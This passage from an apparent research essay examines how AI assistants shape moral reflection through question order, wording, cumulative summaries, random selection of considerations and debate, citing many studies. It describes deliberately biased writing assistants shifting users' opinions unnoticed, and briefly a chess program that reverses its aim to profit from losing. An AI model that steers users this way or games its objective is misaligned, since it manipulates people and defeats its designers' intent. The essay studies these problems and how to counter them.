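Each claim seems plausible, but she can keep only two of them. Suppose an assistant raises them one at a time, and she accepts each claim unless it contradicts what she has already accepted.

If the assistant starts with the drowning child, she accepts that she must save him. It then asks whether distance or the number of other people who could help matters morally. She thinks neither does, and accepts the third claim. When it finally asks about buying the coat, her earlier answers imply that buying it would be wrong, so she rejects the second claim. If the assistant had asked these questions in a different order, she would have rejected one of the other claims.

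| Claim the assistant raises last | What she concludes |
|---|---|
| She may buy the coat | She must spend the money on the distant child |
| The cases do not differ | Something, perhaps distance, matters morally after all |
| She must save the drowning child | Saving him is generous but not required |

The three claims can be put in six orders, and each claim comes last in two of them. She could therefore start from the same convictions and reach any of three moral outlooks, even if the assistant said nothing false and left nothing out. An assistant built to promote giving would only need to ask about the coat last.

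Hardly anyone would conclude that she may let the child in front of her drown. If she refuses to give up the claim that she must save the child, and keeps whichever of the other two claims she accepted first, three of the six orders lead her to give the money away. The other three lead her to decide that the cases differ.

The political theorist Christian List analysed this kind of procedure in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004). In his model, a person considers logically connected claims one after another. If her earlier decisions settle a claim, she follows them. Otherwise, she follows her inclination. List proved that the order can determine whether she accepts a claim or its denial if and only if her inclinations are inconsistent.

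If her inclinations are consistent, everything she accepts follows from them, so two orders cannot lead her to contradictory conclusions. If they are inconsistent, some group of them cannot all be true, though the rest could be if she dropped any one. She will reject whichever member of that group comes last, but she would have accepted it if it had come first.

Order can still matter a little when her inclinations are consistent. Suppose she believes that she must save the drowning child and that the cases do not differ, but has no opinion about buying the coat. She will leave the question of the coat open if the assistant asks about it first, but conclude that she may not buy it if the assistant asks about it last. Order stops mattering altogether only if her inclinations are consistent and already include every relevant claim that follows from them. Someone who meets this condition has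 little need to reflect on the question at hand.

The model describes what happens if people hold on to their earlier answers, but it does not establish that they do. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* points out that the trolley results have several explanations besides reasoning about consistency, including learning from the earlier case. Troop and Lagnado also asked participants in the study of the sailors whether similar legal cases should be treated the same or each decided on its own merits. Only 12% said they should be treated the same, but 63% gave the same verdict on both crews. People may judge cases more consistently than they say they should, or these participants may have thought that both crews deserved the same verdict.

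### Letting earlier answers change

Someone who seeks reflective equilibrium can go back and change any of her first answers, which might seem to remove the problem. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun built a computer model of this process in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). It starts with a set of commitments and a map of the logical connections between claims. The computer chooses a theory that fits the commitments well and covers many claims with few principles. It then adjusts the commitments to fit the theory better, without moving them too far from the initial ones. It repeats both steps until nothing changes.

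In the coat example, the model could give up any of the three claims, including one the person accepted early on. Which one depends on how much weight it puts on simple principles compared with staying close to her original commitments. When two theories or two sets of commitments do equally well, the model may choose between them at random, so the same starting point can lead to more than one equilibrium.

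*Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (Andreas Freivogel, 2023) uses simulations of the model to study agreement. The process increased agreement, although different starting points did not always lead to the same result. This is a moderately encouraging answer to Carlsmith's worry about path dependence. However, how often the simulations agree depends on the claims, their logical connections and the weights, so it is not an estimate of how often human reflection would produce agreement. The simulations also mostly concern different starting points, whereas an assistant that chooses the order of questions can lead even two people who start in the same place to different conclusions.

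### What an assistant can do

An assistant can return to early answers before the person settles on a conclusion. If she has just decided that she may not buy the coat, it can ask which of the three claims she is least sure of and remind her that she may change any of them. Suppose she is 95% sure that she must save the drowning child, 70% sure that the cases do not differ and 60% sure that she may buy the coat. If she always gives up the claim she is least sure of, she gives up the claim about the coat in all six orders. This works only if the order has not changed how sure she is. After a long conversation about distant children, she may be less sure about the coat than she would have been at the start.

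Asking people again may not change their answers much. Troop and Lagnado had 85 psychology students discuss the apprentice's killing in small groups and agree on a verdict. When the students then gave their own verdicts, 74 repeated their group's. The discussion may have persuaded them, or they may have wanted to appear consistent. Either way, an assistant that asks "are you still sure?" will probably get a yes. It would do better to ask how she would resolve the conflict if she had accepted the other two claims first.

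Another remedy is to present the conflicting claims together. The assistant could show the woman all three claims about the coat, explain that they cannot all be true, and describe what follows from giving up each. No claim then benefits from being accepted earlier, though she still has to read one of them first. Evidence suggests that this format also influences what people conclude. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, asked 300 people to consider two versions of the trolley problem, separately or together. In one, they could divert a boxcar and kill one person to save three. In the other, they could drop a man through a trapdoor into a boxcar's path, killing him to save five.

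| Choice | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the boxcar and save three | 75.5% | 18.1% |
| Drop the man and save five | 41% | 45% |
| Do neither | 24.5% (divert), 59% (drop) | 37.2% |

People who saw both cases had time to use only one switch, so some decline in support for diverting was inevitable. Many of them may still have thought that diverting was permissible but that saving five was better. Strikingly, adding a second option greatly reduced support for diverting but did not reduce support for dropping the man. The researchers suggest that when people compare cases, they look for a principle they can easily state, such as saving the most lives or never causing harm. The distinction between harming someone as a means and as a side effect is harder to put into words.

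The same could happen with the coat. A woman who feels a special obligation to the child in front of her, but cannot explain why, may give up this feeling when she sees the three claims side by side. An assistant that presents them together should therefore tell her that there may be a difference even if she cannot state it. It could also ask what she thinks of each case separately before showing her the conflict, so she can see whether the comparison changed her mind.

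It may also help to wait until the end before asking for a verdict. An assistant that asks the woman what she thinks after every consideration gives her a series of answers to defend. The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn found that order effects depend partly on whether people judge at each step or only once at the end. Even with waiting, the first or last consideration may still get too much weight, and waiting doesn't suit a long conversation in which the person wants to think aloud.

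The easiest remedy is to warn people that order matters. Most participants in the study of the sailors did not think the earlier case had influenced them, so many people would at least learn something new from a warning. But there is little reason to expect it to protect them. In the 1993 experiments on conflicting evidence, even after training that included help with understanding the task, people still gave more weight to what came last. In the 2015 trolley experiment, neither expertise nor instructions to consider other versions of the case reduced the effect. Neither study tested a plain warning from an assistant, and a specific warning might work better than general advice to reflect. For example, the assistant could tell the woman that it asked about the drowning child first, that many people answer differently if they start with the coat, and that she can go through the questions again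 in that order.

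## Wording and summarising

After an assistant chooses four considerations and their order, it still has to put them into words. When the wording alone changes people's judgments, psychologists call it a framing effect.

In a classic 1981 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and another with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Both groups faced the same two options, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. But 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the second.

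### How far wording changes moral judgments

Some philosophers argue that people should not trust moral intuitions that depend on wording. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that whether people should trust them depends on how often the wording changes people's answers. If 90% of people given one wording call an act right and only 20% of those given another do, she infers that 70% would have answered differently under the other wording. Across the studies she collected, the average was about 20%, so about 80% would have given the same answer either way. She thinks that is probably reliable enough for people to trust such intuitions until something counts against them.

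The same calculation would give 50 in 100 for the disease problem. Demaree-Cotton left it out because Tversky and Kahneman asked people which programme they favoured, not which was morally right. Most of her studies also varied the order of cases rather than their wording, so her 80% is only indirect evidence about the effect of wording.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments (49,564 participants) that described the same outcomes positively or negatively. The wording shifted moral judgments by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. Correcting for small studies with weak results that had probably gone unpublished reduced this to 0.22. On a question that would otherwise divide people evenly, 0.50 is a difference of about 20 percentage points between the two wordings, and 0.22 is about 9. Effects were about as large when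 no lives were at stake as when lives were.

These estimates are no larger than Demaree-Cotton's, but McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral judgments are less reliable than she suggests. One of their objections is that comparing two groups hides differences among individuals. If a wording pushes some people towards an option and others away from it, the shifts partly cancel, so the difference between the groups understates how many people the wording swayed. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving both wordings to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

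The dispute is also about how much reliability people need. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, argue that framing effects would be a problem even if they were small and affected only a minority of judgments. A person can tolerate more error in a classroom puzzle than in a decision to cut off her brother. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that wording can change how strongly people hold an intuition even when they keep it. This matters in the coat example because the woman may give up whichever claim she holds least firmly.

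Wording could affect the woman more or less than it affects volunteers in experiments. Demaree-Cotton notes that, outside morality, framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong opinions or a personal stake, and the woman is deciding about her own money and mother. But a long conversation contains many choices of wording. If three wordings each had an independent 20% chance of deciding the woman's answer, the chance that at least one would do so would be 49%. Demaree-Cotton also considers this objection, and says she knows of no research on how several frames combine.

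Some critics also doubt that the paired descriptions in these experiments convey the same information. "200 people will be saved" leaves unstated what happens to the other 400. A listener may also infer something from the speaker's choice of words. If an assistant calls the tenth "a sacrifice", the woman may reasonably suspect that the assistant thinks she should not give it. She would be mistaken if the assistant had picked the word for no particular reason.

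### Assistants are sensitive to wording too

A language model's own judgments also depend on how someone describes a situation. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, without changing the conflict. They asked four models from 2024 and 2025 who was at fault, and varied the format of the request.

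| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three identical requests did not all get the same verdict) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A short addition, such as "everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model explained its reasoning before its verdict, not after | 22.8% |
| The same instructions came in the system prompt, where developers put them, not in the user's message | 22.5% |
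| The model got the story with no instructions | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed the verdicts no more than asking again did. Adding other people's opinions could reasonably change a verdict, since those opinions are some evidence. But moving the same instructions elsewhere in the prompt gives a model no new information about who behaved badly.

The last row is closest to how people ordinarily use an assistant. The models blamed the narrator alone 38.2% of the time when they had to give a verdict first, compared with 9.2% when they had no instructions. Some of this difference is appropriate, because someone who tells a story without asking for a verdict may want practical advice. The 55% is also rough, because another model turned the free-form replies into verdicts, and two human checkers agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time. Still, people who ask "was I wrong?" may come away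 with a very different view of themselves than people who describe the same quarrel without asking for a verdict.

A model can also favour whichever option involves doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put it down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend is about to put it down and the driver can stop him. If a model answers "no" both to asking the friend and to stopping him, the deer is left to suffer in the first version and put down in the second.

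Eight models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of the pairs, and five others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, did so in 6% to 25%. These figures overstate how common the problem is, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which different moral theories disagreed. In a random sample from the larger pool, the first eight models averaged 17%, compared with 30% in the selected pairs. Answering "no" to both versions is also not always a mistake, since someone might think that the driver should neither order the deer's death nor interfere with a friend who has decided on it.

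This tendency could affect whether the woman donates. If she asks whether to set up a monthly donation, the assistant might advise her to wait. If she had already set one up and asked whether to cancel it, the same assistant might advise her to leave it in place. Whether she gives would then depend on whether she already had a donation set up, although nobody designed the assistant to produce that result.

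Lee and colleagues also tried four instructions for reducing the effect in the eight models.

| Instruction | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Argue against your first answer, then decide | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Imagine the reversed situation, then decide | 57% | 1% | 42% |

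The two instructions that seem most likely to reduce framing effects made them worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered "no" may use the later steps to justify its answer. Even the better instructions turned some double refusals into double interventions, which are no more consistent. Averages can also hide large differences between models. For example, stating a principle first raised Llama 3.1 8B's double refusals from 49% to 90%.

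### Why summaries are different

If an assistant describes the tenth as a sacrifice, the woman can still remember thinking of it as a debt. A summary is harder to resist, because it tends to replace her memory of the conversation. She also starts the next conversation from the summary, and often the assistant does too, since many assistants replace the early part of a long exchange with a summary or carry notes from one conversation to the next.

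Small distortions can therefore add up. Suppose the woman starts with a 50% chance of saying yes and returns to the question twenty times. Each time, the assistant's summary makes her mother's future care sound slightly less pressing than she did, or the lives saved slightly more vivid, and this adds 0.1 to S. One such summary raises her chance of saying yes only to about 52%, which she would hardly notice. If nothing corrects them, twenty summaries add 2.0 to S and raise her chance to 88%.

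| Summaries | She keeps the whole tilt | A fifth of the accumulated tilt fades before each new summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 5 | 62% | 58% |
| 10 | 73% | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 62% |

The second column allows for forgetting, or for a friend who reminds her of what she used to think. The tilt then levels off at 0.5, because each summary eventually adds only as much as fades. Whether the summaries tilt her in the same direction matters even more. If each were equally likely to tilt her by 0.1 either way and none of it faded, she would end between 40% and 60% about three quarters of the time. A developer should therefore worry less about occasional clumsy summaries than about a small, steady lean that would not be noticeable in any single summary.

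The calculation assumes that tilts add up, and the evidence for that is indirect. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that repeated interaction with a biased AI made people more biased when they judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. Participants changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them. However, judging faces for an afternoon is very different from thinking about charity for a year.

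### What machine summaries change

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) compared summaries by four small or older models with the original news interviews and product reviews. In about 22% of cases, the summary's overall tone (positive, negative or neutral) differed from the original's, nearly always by shifting to or from neutral. In roughly 6%, the summary resembled the beginning of the text much more than the middle. If a summary of a moral conversation did this, it would favour whatever the person said first, before she had thought much about it.

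Newer systems seem to remove emotion more often than they add it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that three AI browsers toned down the anger in 56% of angry news articles and introduced anger into only 2% of the others. Toning down anger may improve a news summary, but in moral reflection a person's anger is sometimes the best sign of what she thinks. If a woman says her brother robbed her and an assistant summarises this as "some concerns about trust", it has removed an accusation she may have meant.

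Accurate summaries can also change opinions. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read factually accurate summaries that GPT-4o wrote without being asked to favour a side. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the average opinion on related issues was 3.47 after Wikipedia's summaries and 3.57 after GPT-4o's. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a liberal slant, the average was 3.67.

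A tenth of a point is a small effect, and Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline. But the unintended lean was about half as large as the deliberate one. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects modest but says they "could compound" for people who often use chatbots for facts.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that people who saw AI search summaries deliberately slanted towards either benefits or harms moved towards the summary's position on four public issues. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle.

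### When the assistant helps her write

People also ask assistants to help them write down what they think, and the assistant's suggestions can change their views. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that began this line of research, in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer, and it influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

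A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others tested whether people can protect themselves from being influenced. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests while an AI model suggested phrases in favour of them. Their opinions were nearly half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help. Opinions shifted even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so the influence did not come only from learning new arguments.

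The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others about it immediately afterwards. Most people who saw the biased suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The study did not measure how long the effect lasted, and it used models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

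Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to remember. The first two would also apply to a summary that the woman approves as her own. If she approves "I believe that distance makes no moral difference", she may later treat the sentence as evidence of what she believes, even though the assistant wrote it.

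### Summaries that people can reject

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, gives members of a group more control over such statements. Each member writes an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to choose one. The members then criticise the chosen draft, the system revises it, and they vote on the result.

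In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred statements written by AI to those written by human mediators about 56% of the time. They also rated the AI statements as clearer and less biased, and group members' views often moved closer together.

These results show that people can accept a machine's summary of what they think, but acceptance is a weak test of accuracy. The system is designed to find statements that people will endorse. An assistant that did the same for one person might become sycophantic and write the summary she would most like to read. Someone reflecting alone benefits more from the chance to criticise a draft, because she can object that "concerns about trust" is not what she said.

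### Practical choices

An assistant can show a person several wordings of an important fact side by side. For example, it could describe the woman's gift both as a tenth of her income and as the price of the family holiday. Velleman's argument implies that these descriptions can move her differently, and seeing both lets her notice if her answer depends on the wording. But noticing may not remove the effect. McDonald and colleagues also found a clear framing effect in experiments where the same people were given both wordings. This is only indirect evidence about side-by-side display, since those participants did not necessarily see the wordings together or know that they were equivalent.

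The assistant's developer can make a similar check by putting the same question to the model in several wordings, including one from the other person's point of view, and telling the user if the answers differ. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results support this, because models changed their verdicts most often in cases where they had given varying answers to identical requests. The developer should put each version to the model separately, because in Lee and colleagues' experiments, merely asking a model to imagine the reversed situation made double refusals almost twice as common.

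A person can also write the summary herself. The writing experiments suggest doing this before seeing the assistant's version and with suggestions turned off, since people shifted even when they rejected every suggestion. She may leave out whatever she found uncomfortable, so the assistant could afterwards list any points she raised but did not include. Correcting the assistant's summary takes less effort but probably protects her less, because she can correct only what she notices, and most participants did not notice the bias.

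Finally, the assistant can keep the full record of the conversation and link each sentence of the summary to the passage it came from. The main argument for this comes from the calculation for the twenty summaries. If the assistant wrote each summary from the record instead of from the previous summary, and she relied only on the latest one, the tilt would stay at 0.1 and her chance of answering yes would stay at 52%. Her later remarks would still reflect any earlier tilt she had absorbed, so the assistant should give proper weight to her first statements.

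Most people won't reread an hour of conversation, but they may check one surprising sentence in a summary if it links to the passage it came from. Alessa and colleagues also propose summarising the beginning, middle and end of a text separately and giving each about a third of the summary. If a woman discussing a loan to her brother mentioned his children only near the end, the summary would then be less likely to leave them out.

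## Randomising what the deliberator sees

In the example of the tenth, the assistant has so far made all the choices itself, but it could leave some of them to chance. The assistant or its developer would write down a pool of ten considerations, draw four at random and present them in a shuffled order. There are 210 possible sets of four and 24 orders for each set, so the woman would get one of 5,040 equally likely presentations.

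The procedure is meant to stop the assistant's leanings from affecting what she hears. If the assistant is biased towards giving, that bias cannot influence the draw, even if it came from the training data and nobody intended it. The draw also changes what she can infer from omissions. A buyer should suspect bad news when Milgrom's salesman leaves something out, but whatever a random draw leaves out is no more likely to favour one side than the other.

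### How much chance decides

Because the ten weights cancel, four considerations drawn at random give an average S of 0, the same as the full hearing, so the draw does not steer her on average. But she gets only one draw. The variance of S, which measures how widely the draws are spread, is

n × v × (N − n)/(N − 1),

where n is the number of considerations she hears, N is the size of the pool and v is the variance of the weights in it. Here this is 4 × 0.44 × 6/9, or about 1.17. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.08. A draw one standard deviation below the average gives her a 25% chance of a yes, and a draw one above gives her 75%. Chance has replaced the assistant as what settles the outcome.

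| Procedure | Standard deviation of S | Chance of a yes, one deviation either way |
|---|---|---|
| Four from the whole pool | 1.08 | 25% to 75% |
| The same, if the last one she hears counts 1.5 times as much | 1.26 | 22% to 78% |
| Eight from the whole pool | 0.88 | 29% to 71% |
| Two from each side | 0.49 | 38% to 62% |

Drawing two considerations from each side helps more than doubling the length of the conversation. It also reduces the risk that the deliberator ends up more than ten percentage points from where a full hearing would leave her. That risk falls from about two in three to about one in three. Shuffling the considerations makes it a matter of luck which one benefits from coming last, but it doesn't remove order effects.

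The average matches the full hearing only because the two sides happen to balance. Four considerations drawn at random from ten carry, on average, four tenths of the total weight, so a random draw tends to make a strong case look weaker than it is. Suppose the pool also includes the fact that she holds the money in trust for her mother, with a weight of −5. If she heard all eleven considerations, her chance of saying yes would be below 1%. But a draw of four leaves out the trust 64% of the time, so her average chance is about 32% unless the assistant mentions the trust whether or not it is drawn.

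### Riggable and influenceable

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies AI systems that learn their reward function, the scoring rule that defines their aim, while acting on what they have learned so far. In the paper's example, a child will become a banker or a doctor depending on the answer she gets from the first parent she asks, and banking offers easier rewards.

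If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, her choice of parent doesn't change the odds, and the process is unriggable. Her choice can still change the result, because the parents may disagree. If they are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals an answer that was already fixed, and the process is uninfluenceable.

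In the formal definitions, h is a complete history of what the system did and observed, and P(R | h) is the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function R after that history. e(h) is the average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities.

- **Unriggable:** from any partial history g, the sum over h of P(h | g, π) × e(h) is the same for every policy π, meaning every way the system might choose its actions.
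- **Uninfluenceable:** some fixed rule P(R | μ) gives the probability of each reward function in each possible environment μ, and for every R and h, P(R | h) equals the sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced, as a random draw shows. Here the woman's conclusion takes the place of the reward function. The assistant numbers the ten considerations, and she then rolls a ten-sided die until she has four different numbers. Every set of four considerations is equally likely under any numbering, so the assistant cannot shift the expected result. But suppose she rolls 1, 2, 3 and 4. Her chance of a yes is 94% if the assistant gave those numbers to the four strongest considerations for giving, and 6% if it gave them to the four strongest against. An uninfluenceable process would give the same chance for that roll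 under every numbering, so this draw is unriggable but influenceable.

This does no harm as long as the assistant cannot predict the roll. Armstrong and colleagues give a case where an unchanged average is not enough. A coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its aim is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the program can reverse the aim, so that it still plays the colour it is given but tries to make the other colour win. White and black are still equally likely to be the colour it wants to win, but the program gains from the change because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

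They suggest making a process uninfluenceable by tying it to something already fixed, such as a message put in an envelope an hour ago. For elections, the Center for Civic Design (2025) similarly recommends drawing the order of names on a ballot with a mechanical device, such as a bingo spinner, and publishing the order only after the deadline for candidates. A developer could fix the pool, number its items in alphabetical order and only then make the draw.

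The woman's conclusion would still be arbitrary. Under these definitions, a die that the assistant cannot affect is part of the environment, so an uninfluenceable process can depend entirely on luck.

### What the draw leaves to the assistant

Someone still decides what goes into the pool that the lottery draws from. The table shows the average S after three changes to the pool, and the corresponding chance of a yes.

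| Change to the pool | Four from the whole pool | Two from each side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| Her mother's care is missing | 0.44 (61%) | 0.20 (55%) |
| The lives saved appear as three considerations, each with a weight of 1.0 | 0.67 (66%) | 0.23 (56%) |
| Five worthless objections to giving join the pool | 0 (50%) | 0.60 (65%) |

Drawing two considerations from each side limits the damage from the first two changes but allows the third to do harm. She still hears two considerations on each side, but the worthless objections take the place of real ones.

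Omissions are probably common. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues asked 1,208 Americans how well eight models' replies to contested questions represented their views. They grouped participants by which of one another's statements they agreed with, and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if its members rated the reply at least 4 out of 5 on average. The average model covered about 39% of the viewpoints, while the eight models' replies together covered 69%. These models are now old, and asking a model to list every view it can might work better than asking it a question. Still, a developer who fills the pool from several models will probably miss less than one who uses a single model.

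Choosing the model that seems most neutral may not help. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had measures of both viewpoint coverage and perceived political neutrality for seven models, and the models that people judged less slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but a bland answer can seem neutral because it leaves so much out.

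*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer viewpoints once they have information about what the user believes. This is a reason to fill the pool before the assistant has any indication of the woman's opinion. But a pool written for everyone would not include her mother's care. The assistant therefore needs information about her circumstances but not her opinion, which is difficult because people usually reveal something of their opinion when they describe their circumstances.

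Changing the odds of a random draw cannot add a perspective that was left out of the pool. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make this point in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* about changing the weights in systems that combine several perspectives. They also point out that if every perspective gets equal weight, splitting one in two can increase its influence although nobody's opinion has changed.

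### Counting considerations

The argument that giving saves lives could be listed as one consideration, or as three about children, parents and whole villages. Splitting it gives it three entries in the random draw instead of one, and raises the chance that she hears at least one version from 40% to 75%. If the three versions shared the original weight of 1.0, the average S would stay at 0. The split favours giving only if she gives the three together more weight than she would have given the one, for example by treating each as a new argument of full strength.

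A designer could group similar arguments, draw groups, and then choose one version from each. Splitting an argument into more versions within its group would then not change how often she hears from that group. But the designer would still have to decide which arguments belong together. The drowning child and the lives saved both concern making a modest sacrifice to rescue people, so they might reasonably share a group. If they did, the average S would fall to −0.4, or 40%.

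People and models both find it hard to tell a new opinion from a reworded one. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, took opinions from Kialo, a debate website, and had GPT-4o write several versions of each. They then mixed versions of different opinions into single paragraphs and asked people and models how many distinct opinions each paragraph contained. GPT-4o gave the right number 29.2% of the time and people 44%. On the 47 paragraphs that all 12 tested models got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high, apparently because the models mistook new phrasings for new opinions. Newer models may do better. The right number was based on how Kialo had divided its debates, so some of the human errors may be reasonable disagreements about where one argument stops and another begins.

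The unit also affects whether a pool looks complete. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares book reviews by people and by models, and reports that the models covered a much smaller share of the human reviewers' perspectives than of their topics. A pool for the woman might likewise mention family, fairness and the effectiveness of aid but omit most of what people think about each.

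The assistant also chooses the wording. If slightly more vivid phrasing adds 0.1 to every consideration in favour, a random four will raise her average S by 0.2, to 55%. The assistant could choose at random between two wordings, but if both are slanted, their average may be too. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) dealt with a similar problem, in which models' scores on a moral questionnaire depended on the direction of the rating scale. It averaged the scores from both directions so that the result would not depend on either, but did not claim that the average was closer to the truth.

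### Arbitrary or steered

A wrong decision harms the woman and the strangers just as much whether bad luck or the assistant caused it. Random selection can also do worse than a competent assistant: if the assistant raised the two strongest considerations on each side, she would end up with exactly the same view as if she had heard every consideration, but only 8% of random draws have that result. Randomising makes most sense when she has reason to distrust the assistant's choices, or cannot tell whether she should.

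Some people would mind being steered more than being wrong, because steering gives someone else control over what they conclude. Chance already influences everyone's moral thinking. "Nature itself nudges; so does the weather," Sunstein writes in an abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Nudging and Choice Architecture*. Unlike the weather, though, a lottery in an assistant is there because a developer decided to let luck influence users, who can fairly ask why the developer did not choose more carefully what to show them.

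The case for randomising is stronger across a population. Suppose 10,000 women face the same ten considerations, and the assistant shows each of them her own random four. About 5,000 will say yes, and the number will nearly always fall between 4,900 and 5,100. If the developer instead drew four considerations once and showed them to everyone, a draw one standard deviation from the average would produce about 7,500 or 2,500 yeses. An assistant that always picked the four most favourable to yes would produce about 9,400. With separate draws, two friends who use the same assistant will also often see different considerations, and each can tell the other what she missed.

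Elections show the same difference between one random draw and many. Kellogg Insight reports that California lists candidates by a randomly drawn alphabet, so that people whose names begin with A do not always come first. The draw still gives one candidate in each race the advantage of being listed first. According to MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, Meredith and Salant found that candidates at the top of the ballot in the state's city council and school board elections won four to five percentage points more often than they would have lower down. Miller (2010), in *Election by Lottery*, considers it far worse to list incumbents first or let a local official choose the order.

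For statewide races, California also rotates the names from one district to the next, which shares the advantage of a good position among the candidates within a single election. Miller notes that the state does not do this for local races. The Tasmanian Electoral Commission's *Robson rotation discussion paper* says that a similar system, which prints several versions of each ballot paper, greatly reduces this advantage, though a small effect remains. The woman's decision is more like a local race in California, because one draw determines the order and there is one result.

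She can still respond sensibly to knowing that luck played a part. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) uses "spread" for cases where what a person would want after better reflection is unpredictable or random. It proposes that an AI acting on humanity's wishes should leave options open in such cases instead of guessing. If the woman suspects that another draw would have changed her mind, she could give a tenth for one year before promising it for life.

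### When a random order is hard to follow

Some considerations make sense only after others. The worry that "the same argument" demands far more than a tenth refers to the drowning child argument, but in five out of six draws that include the worry, she would hear it before that argument or never hear the argument. A random draw can also hide a conflict between her beliefs. She can see the conflict about the coat only with all three claims in front of her, and a draw might give her two.

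There is little direct evidence on how much confusion shuffling causes. Nie and colleagues asked people which side a paragraph of randomly chosen arguments mostly supported, and 85.6% of the answers were correct. The researchers did not test the same arguments in a sensible order, so the errors may have had other causes.

An assistant could explain the drowning child whenever it draws the worry. But the deliberator would then hear the argument for giving more often than the designer intended, and if the argument kept its full weight, the average S would rise to 0.21, or 55%. The designer could avoid this by putting the argument and the worry on a single ticket and always presenting the argument first, because their weights cancel. The deliberator would then sometimes hear five considerations instead of four, and the designer would have to find such pairs in advance.

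## Having assistants argue opposite sides

A random selection of considerations can easily leave out a decisive one, such as the fact that the woman holds her money in trust for her mother. A competent advocate against giving would raise that fact first.

A developer can use advocates in several ways. Two assistants can take opposite sides and debate in front of the deliberator. A single assistant can make the best case for each side, which costs less to run, but then no opponent challenges what it writes. Or a critic can attack the deliberator's current view and leave her to defend it.

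### Why opposed interests might help

Courts and parliaments have long assumed that competing parties bring out the relevant information. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when this is true, provided the decision maker can verify the information the parties give her. Competition may be unnecessary if she is well informed about what matters and what each party wants, and reasons well about their motives. She can then infer a good deal from one party's silence, as the buyer does with Milgrom's salesman.

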